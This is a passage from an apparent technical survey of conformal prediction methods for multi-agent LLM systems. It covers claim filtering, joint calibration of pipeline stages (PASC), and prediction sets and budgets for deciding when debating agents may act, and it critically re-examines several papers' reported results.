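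On MATH, the method reached 90% under this stricter definition while keeping close to 80% of the claims. The ordinary filter missed its targets by the same definition. However, only 64% of the error-free texts at the 90% level contained the right final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter, so a receiver would often get a correct argument without the final answer.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also gave the filtered texts back to a language model and asked it to fill in the gaps, which is close to what a receiving agent does. Without any filtered text, the model's error rate was 28%. With texts filtered at the 95% level, it fell to 10% when the filter kept the premises intact, but only to 26% when the ordinary filter was used. At the 90% level, the rates were about 11% and 17%, respectively.

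The method suits arguments better than lists of facts. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it on biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles, because a person's birthplace doesn't follow from their profession. GPT-4o, which drew the graphs for the main experiments, also had trouble with long solutions.

### Who labels the claims, and how they split them

The theorem guarantees correctness only as the labels in the calibration set define it. Labelling by hand is slow, so the larger studies use language models to label the claims. In Rehman and Yeh's experiments, the model that writes the answer also splits it into claims and labels them, so the same error may lead it to write a false claim and then label it as true.

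Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 claims from biographies, and the students agreed on only 73% of them. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano agreed with each student on about 77%, roughly as often as the students agreed with each other. These agreement rates don't show that any of the three labeled the claims correctly.

Labelling errors can be added to the error level:

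probability that a false claim remains ≤ alpha + probability that a remaining claim is false but would get the label "right"

If labellers would overlook a false claim in 8% of filtered messages, a nominal 90% guarantee that a message contains no false claims falls to 82%. Estimating that error rate requires a second, more careful check of a sample.

Splitting a message into claims can change what a claim means. If a listing page gives the wrong date for a building, "the listing page gives 1978" is still true, but a model that shortens it to "the building dates from 1978" makes it false. The model may also drop a claim, which then never gets scored or labeled. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that merging the claims back into text neither adds nor removes any, and suggest sending the list of claims with the text so that users can check. When the receiver is another agent, the developer can skip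 merging and send only the list.

### True claims that mislead

Suppose the search agent's message correctly reports that the listing page gives 1978 and that the land register gives 1987. If the second statement has a lower score and the filter deletes only that one, the remaining message is still true, but the analyst will probably conclude that the building needs the inspection. Keeping premises with their conclusions doesn't prevent this, since neither statement depends on the other. The developer could link conflicting claims so that the filter keeps or deletes them together, and calibrate on texts filtered in that way.

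Chen and colleagues detect some of these cases with a measure they call sufficient correctness, which checks whether the filtered text still contains enough correct information to work out the answer. They also compute it only for texts that were sufficient before filtering, to separate damage done by the filter from weaknesses in the original answer. But they measure this on test questions, and the conformal guarantee doesn't cover it.

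Marking deletions would also help, because otherwise the analyst can't tell what a missing claim means, just as the robots in CommCP can't tell what silence means. A note such as "construction year: removed as uncertain" contains no claim about the building, so it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

### Claims that are faithful to a false source

The misprinted web page is a harder case because it gives 1978, so a model that compares the claim with the page will give the claim a high score, and a labeller who has only the page will mark it as supported. Chen and colleagues assume that the reference text is accurate and sufficient to answer the question, but a search agent on the open web can't rely on this. The wrong date therefore passes, and the guarantee covers only whether the page supports the claim.

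Labelling the calibration claims against the land register would restore a guarantee about truth, but the filter would keep fewer claims. Claims copied from misprinted pages would count as wrong but still have high scores. If more than 10% of calibration messages contain such a claim, the threshold for a 90% guarantee has to rise to the level of those scores, and the filter will delete most true claims as well. To avoid this, the developer needs a score that uses information from outside the page, such as whether a second, independent source gives the same year.

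## One guarantee for a whole chain of stages: PASC

Conformal factuality covers the claims in a single message, but the letter to the owner depends on three messages. Suppose the date, the conclusion and the letter are each right in 90% of runs. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.9³ = 72.9% of runs. If no two errors occur in the same run, the figure drops to 70%. It stays at 90% only if all three are wrong in the same runs.

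*PASC* (Kotte, 2026), short for Pipeline-Aware Split Conformal prediction, calibrates all the stages of a pipeline together so that one error level covers the whole run. The paper is a single-author preprint from May.

### The union bound and the Bonferroni correction

If three stages each fail in 10 of 100 runs, they have 30 failures between them. Every failed run contains at least one of these failures, so at most 30 runs fail, which gives the worst case of 70%. This is the union bound, which also limits PropUQ-MAS risks under any dependence. The Bonferroni correction uses this bound to keep the total failure rate within 10%. The developer allows each stage a third of that, or 3.33%, and so calibrates each one for 96.7% coverage.

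Bonferroni's excess coverage depends on how often the stages fail together. If they fail independently, all three are covered in 0.967³, or about 90.3%, of runs, which is barely above the 90% target. If they always fail together, joint coverage is 96.7%, and the prediction sets are larger than a 90% guarantee requires. Bonferroni also needs at least 29 labelled calibration cases to set a threshold for 96.7% coverage, compared with nine for 90%.

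### One threshold on the largest score

PASC replaces the three thresholds with one:

1. Run the whole system on n tasks and label the right answer at every stage.
2. For each run, compute the nonconformity score of the right answer at each stage, and keep only the largest of these scores.
3. Compute one threshold from the n maxima, as in split conformal prediction.
4. In a new run, keep every candidate at every stage whose score is no higher than this threshold.

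Suppose the developer has labelled five runs of the inspection system:

| Run | Search agent | Analyst | Writer | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Five runs are too few for a 90% guarantee, because the required rank would be 6. For an 80% guarantee, the rank is 5 and the threshold is 0.80, so every stage keeps all candidates whose probability is at least 0.20. A single difficult run set this threshold, and a useful threshold needs hundreds of runs.

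All three right answers score at or below the threshold exactly when the largest of their scores does. Each run has one such maximum, and if the runs are exchangeable, so are the maxima. By the rank argument, the new run's maximum is then at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − alpha, in which case each of the three prediction sets contains the right answer for its stage. The stages can depend on one another in any way, as can the claims in a filtered message.

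*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) had already used this reduction to a single score for robots that plan several steps, although Kotte presents it as new. It takes the lowest confidence the model gives to the right action at any step, which is equivalent to taking the largest nonconformity score, and proves joint coverage of the whole plan. CommCP took its convention for choosing the right answer from this method. *Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea further back, to a method for testing several hypotheses at once that Westfall and Young published in 1993.

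### When a shared threshold helps

A shared threshold works well when one stage is much harder than the others. Suppose the analyst's and the writer's right answers never score above 0.30, while 90% of the search agent's right answers score below 0.85. PASC sets a threshold of about 0.85, which lets the search agent use the whole error budget. Bonferroni would require 96.7% coverage from the search agent and so produce longer lists of years.

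The same threshold is looser than necessary for the writer, however. It keeps every draft that scores up to 0.85, although a cut-off of 0.30 would always include the right one. Whether PASC is tighter than an equal Bonferroni split depends on which stage's extra candidates create more work for the receiver, so Kotte's claim that it is tighter isn't true in general.

The scores must also be on comparable scales. If the writer's scores are negative log-probabilities of up to 40, and the search agent's scores lie between 0 and 1, the writer determines the maximum in nearly every run. A threshold of 25 would then accept every possible year. Timans and colleagues avoid this by replacing each score with its rank among the calibration scores of the same stage and taking the largest rank.

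With very few runs, the correction can fall short of its target. For example, with five runs and an 80% target, it sets each stage's threshold at that stage's largest score. If the three stages are independent, joint coverage is then (5/6)³, or about 58%. The shortfall shrinks as the number of runs grows, and a developer can avoid it by using separate labelled runs to convert scores into ranks.

### Results on a text-extraction pipeline

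Kotte tested PASC on three small language models in sequence, not on LLM agents. The first finds names in a sentence, the second links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and the third assigns it one of 18 types, such as person or organisation. The test used 1,000 news sentences for calibration and 500 for evaluation, with five resamplings. The table gives the share of sentences for which all three stages counted as covered:

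| Target | Separate calibration | Bonferroni | PASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 65.7% | 88.7% | 76.6% |

Kotte emphasises the middle row, where PASC has the highest coverage and all three methods have the same average set size, 1.083. In a further test, Kotte added synthetic stages derived from the real outputs. With six stages, coverage under separate calibration fell to about 53%, while PASC stayed near its target. The 53% matches what we would expect if the stages were independent (0.9⁶ = 0.531), so the test illustrates how coverage losses compound but doesn't show how real stages behave.

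### Why 96.4% needs an explanation

With 1,000 calibration cases, a 90% target and no tied scores, the threshold is the 901st smallest of the cases' maximum scores. Expected coverage is then 901/1,001, or 90.0%, and PASC's theorem gives an upper bound of 90.1%. Random variation in the calibration set and the 500 test sentences gives coverage a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so coverage of 96.4% is almost four standard deviations above the expected value.

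Ties are the most likely cause. PASC has the same coverage at the 95% and 90% targets, and Kotte reports that PASC's threshold was the same in every resampling at the 90% target. If the two targets also share a threshold, the 901st through 951st maxima must all be equal, so at least 51 of the 1,000 calibration sentences have the same score. A tie this large would raise expected coverage to at least 95%.

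The paper states the cap without the allowance for ties. *Conformal Cascade* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to systems that pass hard questions to larger language models, attributes some of its own unexpectedly low error rates to ties.

If ties are the cause, the guarantee still holds, but the extra 6 points mean the threshold is looser than a 90% target requires, which is not an advantage over Bonferroni.

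The zero spread between resamplings is also odd. Even with a fixed threshold, five different sets of 500 test sentences are unlikely to all have exactly 482 covered, so the test sentences were probably the same each time.

### Signs that the calibration and test sentences differ

At the 80% target, PASC covers 76.6% of sentences. Kotte explains that the method works best at stricter targets, but the theorem holds at every error level. The 3.4-point shortfall is about 1.5 standard deviations, so it could still be chance.

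Another of Kotte's checks suggests a systematic cause. The name finder, calibrated alone for 90% coverage, covered only 86.0% of the test sentences. When Kotte pooled the calibration and test sentences and split them at random 200 times, coverage averaged 90.2%, as the theory predicts. At the 95% target, the gap was larger (90.6% against 95.0%) and exceeded three standard deviations. The test sentences were evidently harder than the calibration sentences, so the two sets weren't exchangeable.

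At the 90% target, the 86.5% coverage from separate calibration was almost the same as the coverage of the name finder alone. The other two stages added hardly any failures, so the pipeline behaved almost like a single stage. When Kotte sorted the sentences by how unsure the name finder was, every failure of all three methods fell in the hardest fifth, where separate calibration covered 30% of sentences, Bonferroni 67% and PASC 82%. Failures compounded visibly across stages only at the 80% target, where the name finder covered 78.6% and the full chain 65.7%.

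Kotte also reports a joint coverage of 83.4% for the best unequal Bonferroni split found, which gives 9% to the name finder and 0.5% to each of the others. This is below the 90% that the union bound guarantees. It is also impossible on the same data and scores, because each threshold is at least as loose as under separate calibration, which covered 86.5%.

### Why the set sizes are the same

A looser threshold can only add candidates to a set, so if the right answer enters the set in another 10% of sentences, those sets must have grown. Three methods with such different coverage therefore shouldn't have identical set sizes.

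The full results suggest an explanation, because the reported average equals the set size of the third stage alone in all nine combinations of method and target. The average therefore probably leaves out the name finder, where nearly all the failures occurred, and so can't show that PASC achieves its coverage without larger sets.

With 500 calibration sentences, the results look more like an ordinary trade-off between coverage and set size. PASC covered 93.4% with an average set size of 1.122, and Bonferroni covered 93.9% with an average set size of 1.142.

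### Scores that measure confidence instead of correctness

The theorem requires the score of the right answer at each stage. The formulas Kotte gives for the experiment use the model's own first choice instead:

- For the name finder, the score is one minus the probability of the predicted tag, at the position where this is largest.
- For linking, it is one minus the score of the top-ranked entry.
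- For typing, it is one minus the probability of the most likely type.

None of these formulas uses a label. If the search agent used them and gave the misprinted 1978 a probability of 0.98, its score would be 0.02, and the stage would count as covered. The theorem would still apply, but only to the event that the models are about as confident in the new run as in most calibration runs. That could happen in 90% of runs even if all three models were wrong every time.

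The algorithm has the same ambiguity. Its last line accepts a run if the largest score is no higher than the threshold. Nobody could apply this rule to a new run if the scores are for the right answers, because those are unknown. The rule is easy to apply if the scores are for the model's own choices, but it then accepts about 90% of runs however many are wrong.

The definitions earlier in the paper refer to true labels, so the experiment's code may differ from the printed formulas. Kotte traced 200 predictions by hand, but only to confirm that the largest score was below the threshold exactly when all three stages' scores were. Reporting how often the three sets contained the labelled answers would settle the question. Without that figure, the experiment doesn't show that PASC controls errors, though the theorem doesn't depend on the experiment.

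### A two-stage test with true labels

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) tests joint coverage more cleanly. A language model sorts network traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack, and then classifies each attack as one of four variants. Both stages use the score of the true label. Li applied the Bonferroni correction, allowing 5% error at each stage, to six open models and two datasets.

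Joint coverage averaged 92.7% against a target of 90%, and the lowest of the 12 values was 89.4%. With Bonferroni, coverage exceeded the target by more on the dataset where failures at the two stages were correlated. In one dataset, the failures were almost uncorrelated (0.01 on average), and coverage was between 89.4% and 91.3%. In the other, the correlation was 0.58, and coverage was between 93.4% and 96.2%.

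The failures coincided because some inputs were hard for every model. On the second dataset, the correlation between the stages' failures was 0.51 whether one model handled both stages or two different models did. Using a different model for each stage therefore doesn't make the failures independent.

When steps tend to fail on the same runs, a chain that any single failure would spoil succeeds more often, but an agent meant to catch another's error is more likely to miss it. In Li's example, two steps each fail 5% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their failures lowers the chance that at least one fails from 9.8% to 8.3%, but raises the chance that both fail from 0.25% to 1.7%.

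Nearly all the prediction sets contained one answer or none. When a model's first choice is right more often than the target requires, the threshold starts to reject correct answers with slightly lower confidence. Using only the first choice gave higher joint coverage in all 12 configurations, 94.3% on average, but without a guarantee. A developer can keep the guarantee and avoid empty sets by always including the first choice, since adding a candidate never reduces coverage.

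### What an agent system would need

Kotte suggests that PASC applies directly to agents, such as a planner, a tool and a critic, but doesn't test this. To use it this way, a developer would have to meet several requirements.

Every intermediate message needs a label, so 1,000 runs with three stages require 3,000 labels. This is feasible for dates and conclusions, but a plan or a critique rarely has one right answer. The labels also have to reflect whether a message is true, not just whether it follows from its input. Suppose the set of dates contains both 1978 and the true year, 1987, but the analyst reads only 1978 because it was rated more likely. Its conclusion follows correctly from 1978, so it would be labeled right if the labels measured only faithfulness to the input. Every stage would then count as covered even though the letter was wrong.

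Each calibration case is a complete run of the system, so thirty messages from ten runs count as ten cases, and labelled dates from some runs can't be combined with labelled letters from others.

PASC assumes a fixed number of stages in a fixed order. The proof would still work if an orchestrator varied the number of messages, since each run has one maximum, but the orchestrator would have to choose the steps the same way it did during calibration. Changing any agent's model or prompt requires new calibration runs.

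The prediction sets themselves can change a run. If the search agent sent only its first choice during calibration and now sends two years, the analyst receives a kind of message that never appeared in the calibration runs. To handle this, Li's system runs the second stage once for every category in the first stage's set. Ren and colleagues instead calibrate on sequences in which every earlier action was right. During use, a person picks the right action from any set with more than one option, so the run continues as in calibration as long as the sets contain the right action. They use 400 calibration scenarios and a stricter error level so that a particular calibration set reaches the target with 99% probability.

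### Guaranteeing only the final output

If only the next agent uses the date and the conclusion, the developer can calibrate the letter alone. This requires one label per run and places no conditions on the messages in between, but the calibration cases must be complete runs.

In the five-run example, the writer's largest score is 0.30, so an 80% guarantee for the letter alone would keep only drafts with a probability of at least 0.70. The joint threshold of 0.80 keeps drafts with a probability of at least 0.20. The joint guarantee also covers the letter, but it leaves the receiver with more drafts to choose from.

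The two guarantees also differ in which runs count as failures. If the building dates from 1978 and the search agent's set contains only 1974, the conclusion and the letter can still be right. If they are, the run is a success under a final-output guarantee but a failure under a joint guarantee. The joint guarantee is harder to meet, but it is worth having when people or other agents use the intermediate messages, for example if the date also goes into the manager's records. For a system that only sends letters, the final-output guarantee is closer to what the manager cares about.

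### Messages certified by different owners

PASC needs scores from every stage on the same runs. If three companies supply the three agents, they may not share their scores, and each may know only its own failure rate. The union bound still works because it needs only an error level for each stage. If the owners certify error levels of 5% for the search agent, 3% for the analyst and 2% for the writer, all three messages are valid with probability at least 90%. *TRAQ* (2023) applies the union bound to question answering. It calibrates the document retriever and the language model at separate error levels, then adds the two levels.

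Each certificate must hold for the inputs that the agent receives in this system. A 3% error level that the analyst's owner measured on correct dates doesn't cover the analyst's behaviour when the date is wrong. The sum is still valid if the 3% holds whenever the date is right, because runs with a wrong date are already counted as the search agent's errors. If the guarantees are conditional in this way, the success rates can also be multiplied, but 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 gives 90.3%, barely more than 90%.

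A step needs no share of the error budget if ordinary software performs it exactly for every answer in the set it receives. Li found such a case by accident in an earlier version of the security test, where the second label was just a renaming of the first. The renaming produced a correlation of 0.78 unrelated to the models' behaviour.

Someone who can see which stages failed on a common set of labelled runs can improve on the sum. For two stages,

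P(at least one fails) = P(stage 1 fails) + P(stage 2 fails) − P(both fail)

Li shows that one can safely subtract overlaps from the sum of the stages' failure rates along a set of links that connects all the stages without forming a loop. For three stages, that means subtracting two overlaps. If all three stages fail in the same 5% of runs, the sum is 15%, and subtracting two overlaps of 5% gives the right answer, 5%. Subtracting the overlap of every pair would give 0, which is too low.

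Measuring the overlap takes many runs because the two stages rarely fail together. If both fail in 0.5% of runs, a developer needs about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

Counting failed runs directly is usually better if the data allow it. With audits of 397 runs for one dataset and 109 for the other, Li's upper confidence limit on the joint failure rate averaged 12.4%, worse than the 10% from the union bound. With 3,500 and 1,376 runs, it fell to 8.6%. When Li instead audited each stage and the overlap separately and combined the three limits, the result was 9.9%. For owners who can't pool their data, adding up their error levels is therefore almost as good.

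## Deciding when a group of agents may act: Conformal Social Choice

PASC covers agents that do different steps of a job in sequence. When several agents debate the same question, as in DebUnc, the system has to decide whether to act on their answer or ask a person. Many debate systems act as soon as all the agents agree. This is quick, but agents can persuade one another of a wrong answer, and the system can't distinguish that agreement from agreement on the right one.

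Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose a different rule, Conformal Social Choice, in *From Debate to Decision*. The rule converts the result of a debate into a prediction set, and the system acts only if the set contains exactly one answer.

### One question from debate to decision

The procedure has five steps:

1. Three agents that run different models debate for four rounds. They answer independently in the first round. In each later round, they read a summary of the previous round's arguments and probabilities.
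2. In every round, each agent states a probability for every answer option.
3. Software averages the three probabilities for each option. Statisticians call this a linear opinion pool.
4. Split conformal prediction turns the averages into a prediction set. The nonconformity score is one minus the average, and the threshold comes from debates on labelled questions.
5. If the set contains one answer, the system acts on it. If it contains several, a person gets the list. If it is empty, a person reviews the whole question.

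Suppose the property manager's system asks three agents to choose among four construction years. The first two have read the page with the misprint. The third has seen the land register, but the others have nearly persuaded it. In the final round they state these probabilities:

| Year | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
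| 1987 (right) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 1974 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1991 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With 199 calibration questions and alpha = 0.05, the threshold is the 190th smallest score among the right answers. If that score is 0.90, the set contains every year with an average probability of at least 0.10, here 1978 and 1987. All three agents favour 1978, so a system that acts on agreement would send the wrong letter, while Conformal Social Choice shows the manager both years.

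The margin is narrow, though. If the third agent had given 1987 a probability of 0.11, the average would have been 0.08. The set would then have contained only 1978, and the letter would have gone out.

Averaging preserves the third agent's remaining doubt, which a majority vote would discard. As always in conformal prediction, the probabilities don't have to be calibrated. The calibration questions go through the full debate, so the threshold reflects the agents' influence on one another, as long as the debate works the same way later.

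### When the agents agree on a wrong answer

Wang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, three models from 2025. The main test covered 8,312 questions from eight MMLU-Pro subjects, with up to ten options per question. They also used LogiQA (8,678 logic questions) and GPQA Extended (546 graduate-level science questions), both with four options per question. They used half of each set for calibration and, in each round, set a separate threshold for each MMLU-Pro subject and each of the other two benchmarks.

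Debate made the agents more accurate overall. In engineering, for example, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 68% in the first round to 80% in the last. But of the 1,963 MMLU-Pro test questions on which the agents initially disagreed, 469 (23.9%) ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer. On another 117 questions, the agents agreed at the start and ended with a unanimous wrong answer. In total, 586 of the 4,158 test questions ended in a unanimous error, and about one in seven unanimous answers was wrong.

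At the 5% error level, coverage in individual rounds ranged from 93.0% to 97.6% across the three benchmarks. Averaged over 20 random splits of the MMLU-Pro questions, coverage was between 94.4% and 95.6% for every subject and round, as the theorem predicts.

The final-round sets contained more than one answer for 480 of the 586 unanimous errors (81.9%), so the system would have acted on the other 106. They also contained more than one answer for 31.9% of the 3,434 correct unanimous answers, so a person would have had to review about 1,100 correct answers. Errors made up 4.3% of the unanimous answers that needed no review, compared with 14.6% of all unanimous answers.

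These totals hide large differences between subjects:

| Questions | Average probability needed to stay in the set | Average set size | Unanimous errors | Errors flagged | Correct unanimous answers escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.003 | 6.91 | 162 | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Health | 0.008 | 4.13 | 67 | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Engineering | 0.005 | 3.84 | 83 | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Psychology | 0.017 | 2.45 | 68 | 91.2% | 43.3% |
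| Chemistry | 0.010 | 1.81 | 63 | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Economics | 0.020 | 1.65 | 50 | 62.0% | 26.5% |
| Physics | 0.027 | 1.27 | 58 | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Maths | 0.260 | 1.01 | 35 | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| LogiQA | 0.023 | 3.00 | 1,042 | 90.8% | 74.2% |
| GPQA | 0.010 | 2.75 | 63 | 87.3% | 61.6% |

On law questions, the procedure flags nearly all errors because it flags nearly every question. For about one in 20 of these questions, the agents assigned an average probability below 0.3% to the right answer. To contain the right answer for 95% of questions, the sets therefore have to include options that the agents considered very unlikely.

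In maths, by contrast, the agents were unanimously wrong on only 35 of the 676 test questions, and a 95% guarantee allows about 34 misses. The procedure can meet its target with a single answer on almost every question, so 31 of the 35 errors get through. A developer who wants to catch them needs to set a lower error level, even though the agents are most accurate in maths.

A second experiment replaced Qwen-3 with Amazon's Nova Pro and covered five of the subjects. The method flagged 77.4% of 424 unanimous errors, but coverage in physics was only 90.5% to 92.6%. Over the 20 splits with the original models, physics coverage had a standard deviation of roughly 1 point, so chance probably doesn't explain the larger shortfalls. Wang and colleagues describe this as variation between groups of models and subjects, but the theorem holds for any group of models if the questions are exchangeable.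 The split may be the cause, since the paper calls it random in one place but elsewhere describes the test questions as the second half of each dataset.

### Simple thresholds flag about as many errors

Wang and colleagues also tried three simpler rules on the same averaged probabilities. Under the first, the group acts if the top answer has an average probability of at least 0.95. The second replaces 0.95 with a cut-off tuned on the calibration questions, and the third uses a tuned limit on the entropy of the averaged distribution.

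| Rule | Unanimous errors flagged | Correct unanimous answers escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal set | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Fixed cut-off of 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Tuned cut-off | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Tuned entropy limit | 80.0% | 35.1% |

They acknowledge that the simple rules do about as well. The fixed cut-off doesn't use calibration data, and in maths it did much better, flagging 60% of the unanimous errors while escalating 6.3% of the correct answers.

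Conformal prediction adds the coverage guarantee and the list of candidates. The list is useful only if it contains the right answer, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how often it does. On MMLU-Pro, the final-round sets omitted the right answer on about 215 questions. In 108 of these cases, the set contained a single wrong answer. Of those, 106 were the unflagged unanimous errors, and in the other two the agents did not all agree. Even if the remaining omissions all occurred among the 480 flagged errors, about 370 of those lists would still contain the right answer. Longer lists save a reviewer less work, and in law the reviewer would still have to choose from about seven of the ten options.

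### Why a single answer is not 95% certain

The 95% coverage applies to all prediction sets together. Suppose a system processes 1,000 questions and its sets miss the right answer on 50. If 200 of the sets contain only one answer, all 50 misses could be among them. Only 150 of those 200 answers would then be right, so accuracy on them would be 75% even though overall coverage is 95%.

LogiQA is a milder, real example. First-round coverage was 95.2%, but the roughly 630 sets with a single answer were right only 91.0% of the time.

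Coverage limits wrong actions as a share of all questions, as it does for the analyst agent that acts only when every year in its set leads to the same conclusion. If the developer chooses the round in advance, the system acts on a wrong answer for at most 5% of questions on average. In the final MMLU-Pro round, it would have acted on a wrong answer for 108 of 4,158 questions, or 2.6%.

### Stopping at the first single answer

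Four rounds with three agents take 12 model calls per question. To reduce that number, Wang and colleagues also tested a rule that stops the debate at the first round in which the set contains a single answer. With this rule, on MMLU-Pro at the 5% error level, the system acted on 98.2% of maths questions, 52.6% of engineering questions and 6.2% of law questions.

Accuracy on questions settled before the final round ranged from 90.0% to 96.8% across subjects. When the debate stopped as soon as the agents agreed, accuracy ranged from 67.9% to 94.9%. The paper attributes the difference to selection, because the conformal rule leaves more of the doubtful questions to people. The 81.9% flagging rate does not apply to this rule either, since the system may already have acted on a question in an earlier round.

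The coverage guarantee for a fixed round doesn't extend to a round that the system picks by looking at the sets. Suppose that in each of four rounds, the sets miss the right answer on a different 50 of 1,000 questions. If each of those sets contains only one answer, which is wrong, and none of these questions had a single-answer set in an earlier round, the system acts wrongly on 200 questions even though coverage is 95% in every round. By the union bound from the section on PASC, this 20% error rate is the worst case for four rounds at 5% each.

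In practice, misses overlap between rounds. The published rates imply that the system acted on wrong answers to about 5.3% of maths questions and 2.8% of LogiQA questions. But answers that took longer to settle were less reliable. On LogiQA, single answers were right 91.0% of the time when they first appeared in the first round, 89.1% in the second, 80.7% in the third and 81.1% in the fourth.

A developer could restore the guarantee by calibrating each round at 1.25%, but this would probably make the sets too large to be useful. At a 1% error level, the average final-round set contained 4.0 options in maths and 9.2 in law. The sets also tended to grow during the debate, because agents become more confident even when they are wrong. This pushes the right answer's average probability towards zero.

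### Guarantees for a stopping time chosen during the debate

Repeated checks cause the same problem in other fields. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) studies software that searches for the best solution to a planning problem and has to decide when to stop. If the software tests hundreds of times whether its solution is good enough, the chance of at least one false "yes" grows with each test. The paper calibrates one threshold on whole runs, so the guarantee covers the first time a run crosses it.

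A debate system could use PASC's approach for this, treating each round as a stage. With probability at least 95%, all four sets then contain the right answer, so the system may stop after any round. *COINS* (2026) studies this kind of simultaneous coverage for a single outcome as information about it arrives in stages.

The shared threshold has to be at least as high as the highest threshold for any single round. In law, the separate thresholds rise from 0.980 in the first round to 0.997 in the last. With a shared threshold, first-round sets would include options with an average probability as low as 0.3%, instead of 2%, so even fewer sets would contain a single answer.

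The developer can also calibrate only the round at which the system stops. *Active Spiking Perception* (2026), a paper on 3D object recognition, runs a fixed stopping rule on every calibration case and records the score at the stopping time. Each case then has one score, so ordinary split conformal prediction applies without a correction for the earlier checks. For a debate, the rule might be to stop when all agents agree. The rule must not depend on the threshold being calibrated, so the system cannot stop at the first single-answer set unless the developer uses separate labelled questions to determine when to stop. The final set may also contain several answers, and a person then still has to decide.

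Ville's inequality (1939) is a more general tool. If a gambler starts with £1 in a fair game and can't go into debt, the probability of ever reaching £20 is at most 1/20, however long the gambler plays. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses this inequality to construct prediction sets whose guarantee holds even if the decision when to stop depends on the data so far. To apply this method across the rounds of one debate, a developer would need a measure of evidence that behaves like the gambler's money. This is difficult because agents repeat one another's arguments, so a further round of agreement may not be new evidence.

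Two related methods address different problems. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) decides when to end a debate by applying Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s to a language model's ratings of how far the agents agree. The method assumes these ratings are reliable and tests whether the debate has gone on long enough, so it can still accept a wrong answer that all the agents share. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) controls the average miss rate over a stream of cases, whenever the stream is stopped, which is different from stopping during a single case.

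### Bounding wrong actions directly: Budgeted Act-or-Defer

In June, several of the same researchers proposed a rule designed for stopping early. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the system acts and is wrong, whichever round it stops in. The user chooses this bound, called the budget.

After each round, software summarises the debate in two numbers: the top answer's average probability and its lead over the runner-up. It then finds the k calibration debates with the most similar numbers at that round and calculates how often their top answers were right. From this share it subtracts two safety margins:

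lower bound = share right among k neighbours − allowance for differences between neighbours − √(ln(12/0.03) / 2k)

The square root allows for chance. The 12 comes from four rounds and three choices of k (128, 256 and 512), and 0.03 is the accepted probability that any of the 12 bounds fails. The software uses the highest of the three bounds, and the system acts if that bound reaches the required level. Otherwise the debate continues, and after the fourth round a person takes over.

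The budget covers the 0.03, a reserve of 0.02 for information lost in the summary, and the remaining risk of acting on a wrong answer. A 20% budget leaves 15% for this risk, so the lower bound has to reach 0.85. Suppose 97% of 512 neighbours were right and the allowance for differences is 0.03. The bound is 0.97 − 0.03 − 0.076, or about 0.86, so the system acts. With a 15% budget, the bound would have to reach 0.90, so the debate would continue.

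This also explains why the system never acted at a 10% budget in the experiments. At that budget, the bound has to reach 0.95, but it could only reach 0.92 even if all 512 neighbours were right and identical to the new case. The developer would need about 1,200 such neighbours to reach 0.95.

### What the budget assumes

The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The calibration questions and the new question come from the same population.
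- The answer and the summary depend only on what the agents have stated so far.
- The allowance for differences between neighbours is large enough.
- Any debate that qualifies for action is nearly as likely to be right as the average debate with the same two numbers, to within the reserve of 0.02.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the third or fourth assumption can fail, its probability of failure must be added to the budget. They tested the third by doubling the allowance, which reduced the share of questions the system acted on by only 1 to 3 percentage points. For the fourth, they compared predictions from the two numbers with predictions from four and found almost no difference in the cases where the system acted.

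That comparison is weak evidence for the fourth assumption, because all four numbers come from the same averaged probabilities. If all three agents quote the misprinted page, their answer is certainly wrong, even if 97% of debates with the same numbers end in a right answer. Taken literally, the assumption rules out such debates. The assumption may only need to hold on average among the debates that reach each round, but the published proof uses the stricter version. The researchers say that their checks can expose a bad summary but can't prove that a summary is good enough.

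### What the system achieved within its budget

The experiments used the same three models and four rounds on six benchmarks. The budget for each benchmark was a multiple of the agents' error rate if the system acted on every final-round answer. The researchers used training data to choose the multiple so that wrong actions would use at most a tenth of the budget.

| Benchmark | Error if it always acts | Budget | Questions acted on | Right among these | Wrong actions, share of all questions |
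|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 9.4% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% | 2.7% |

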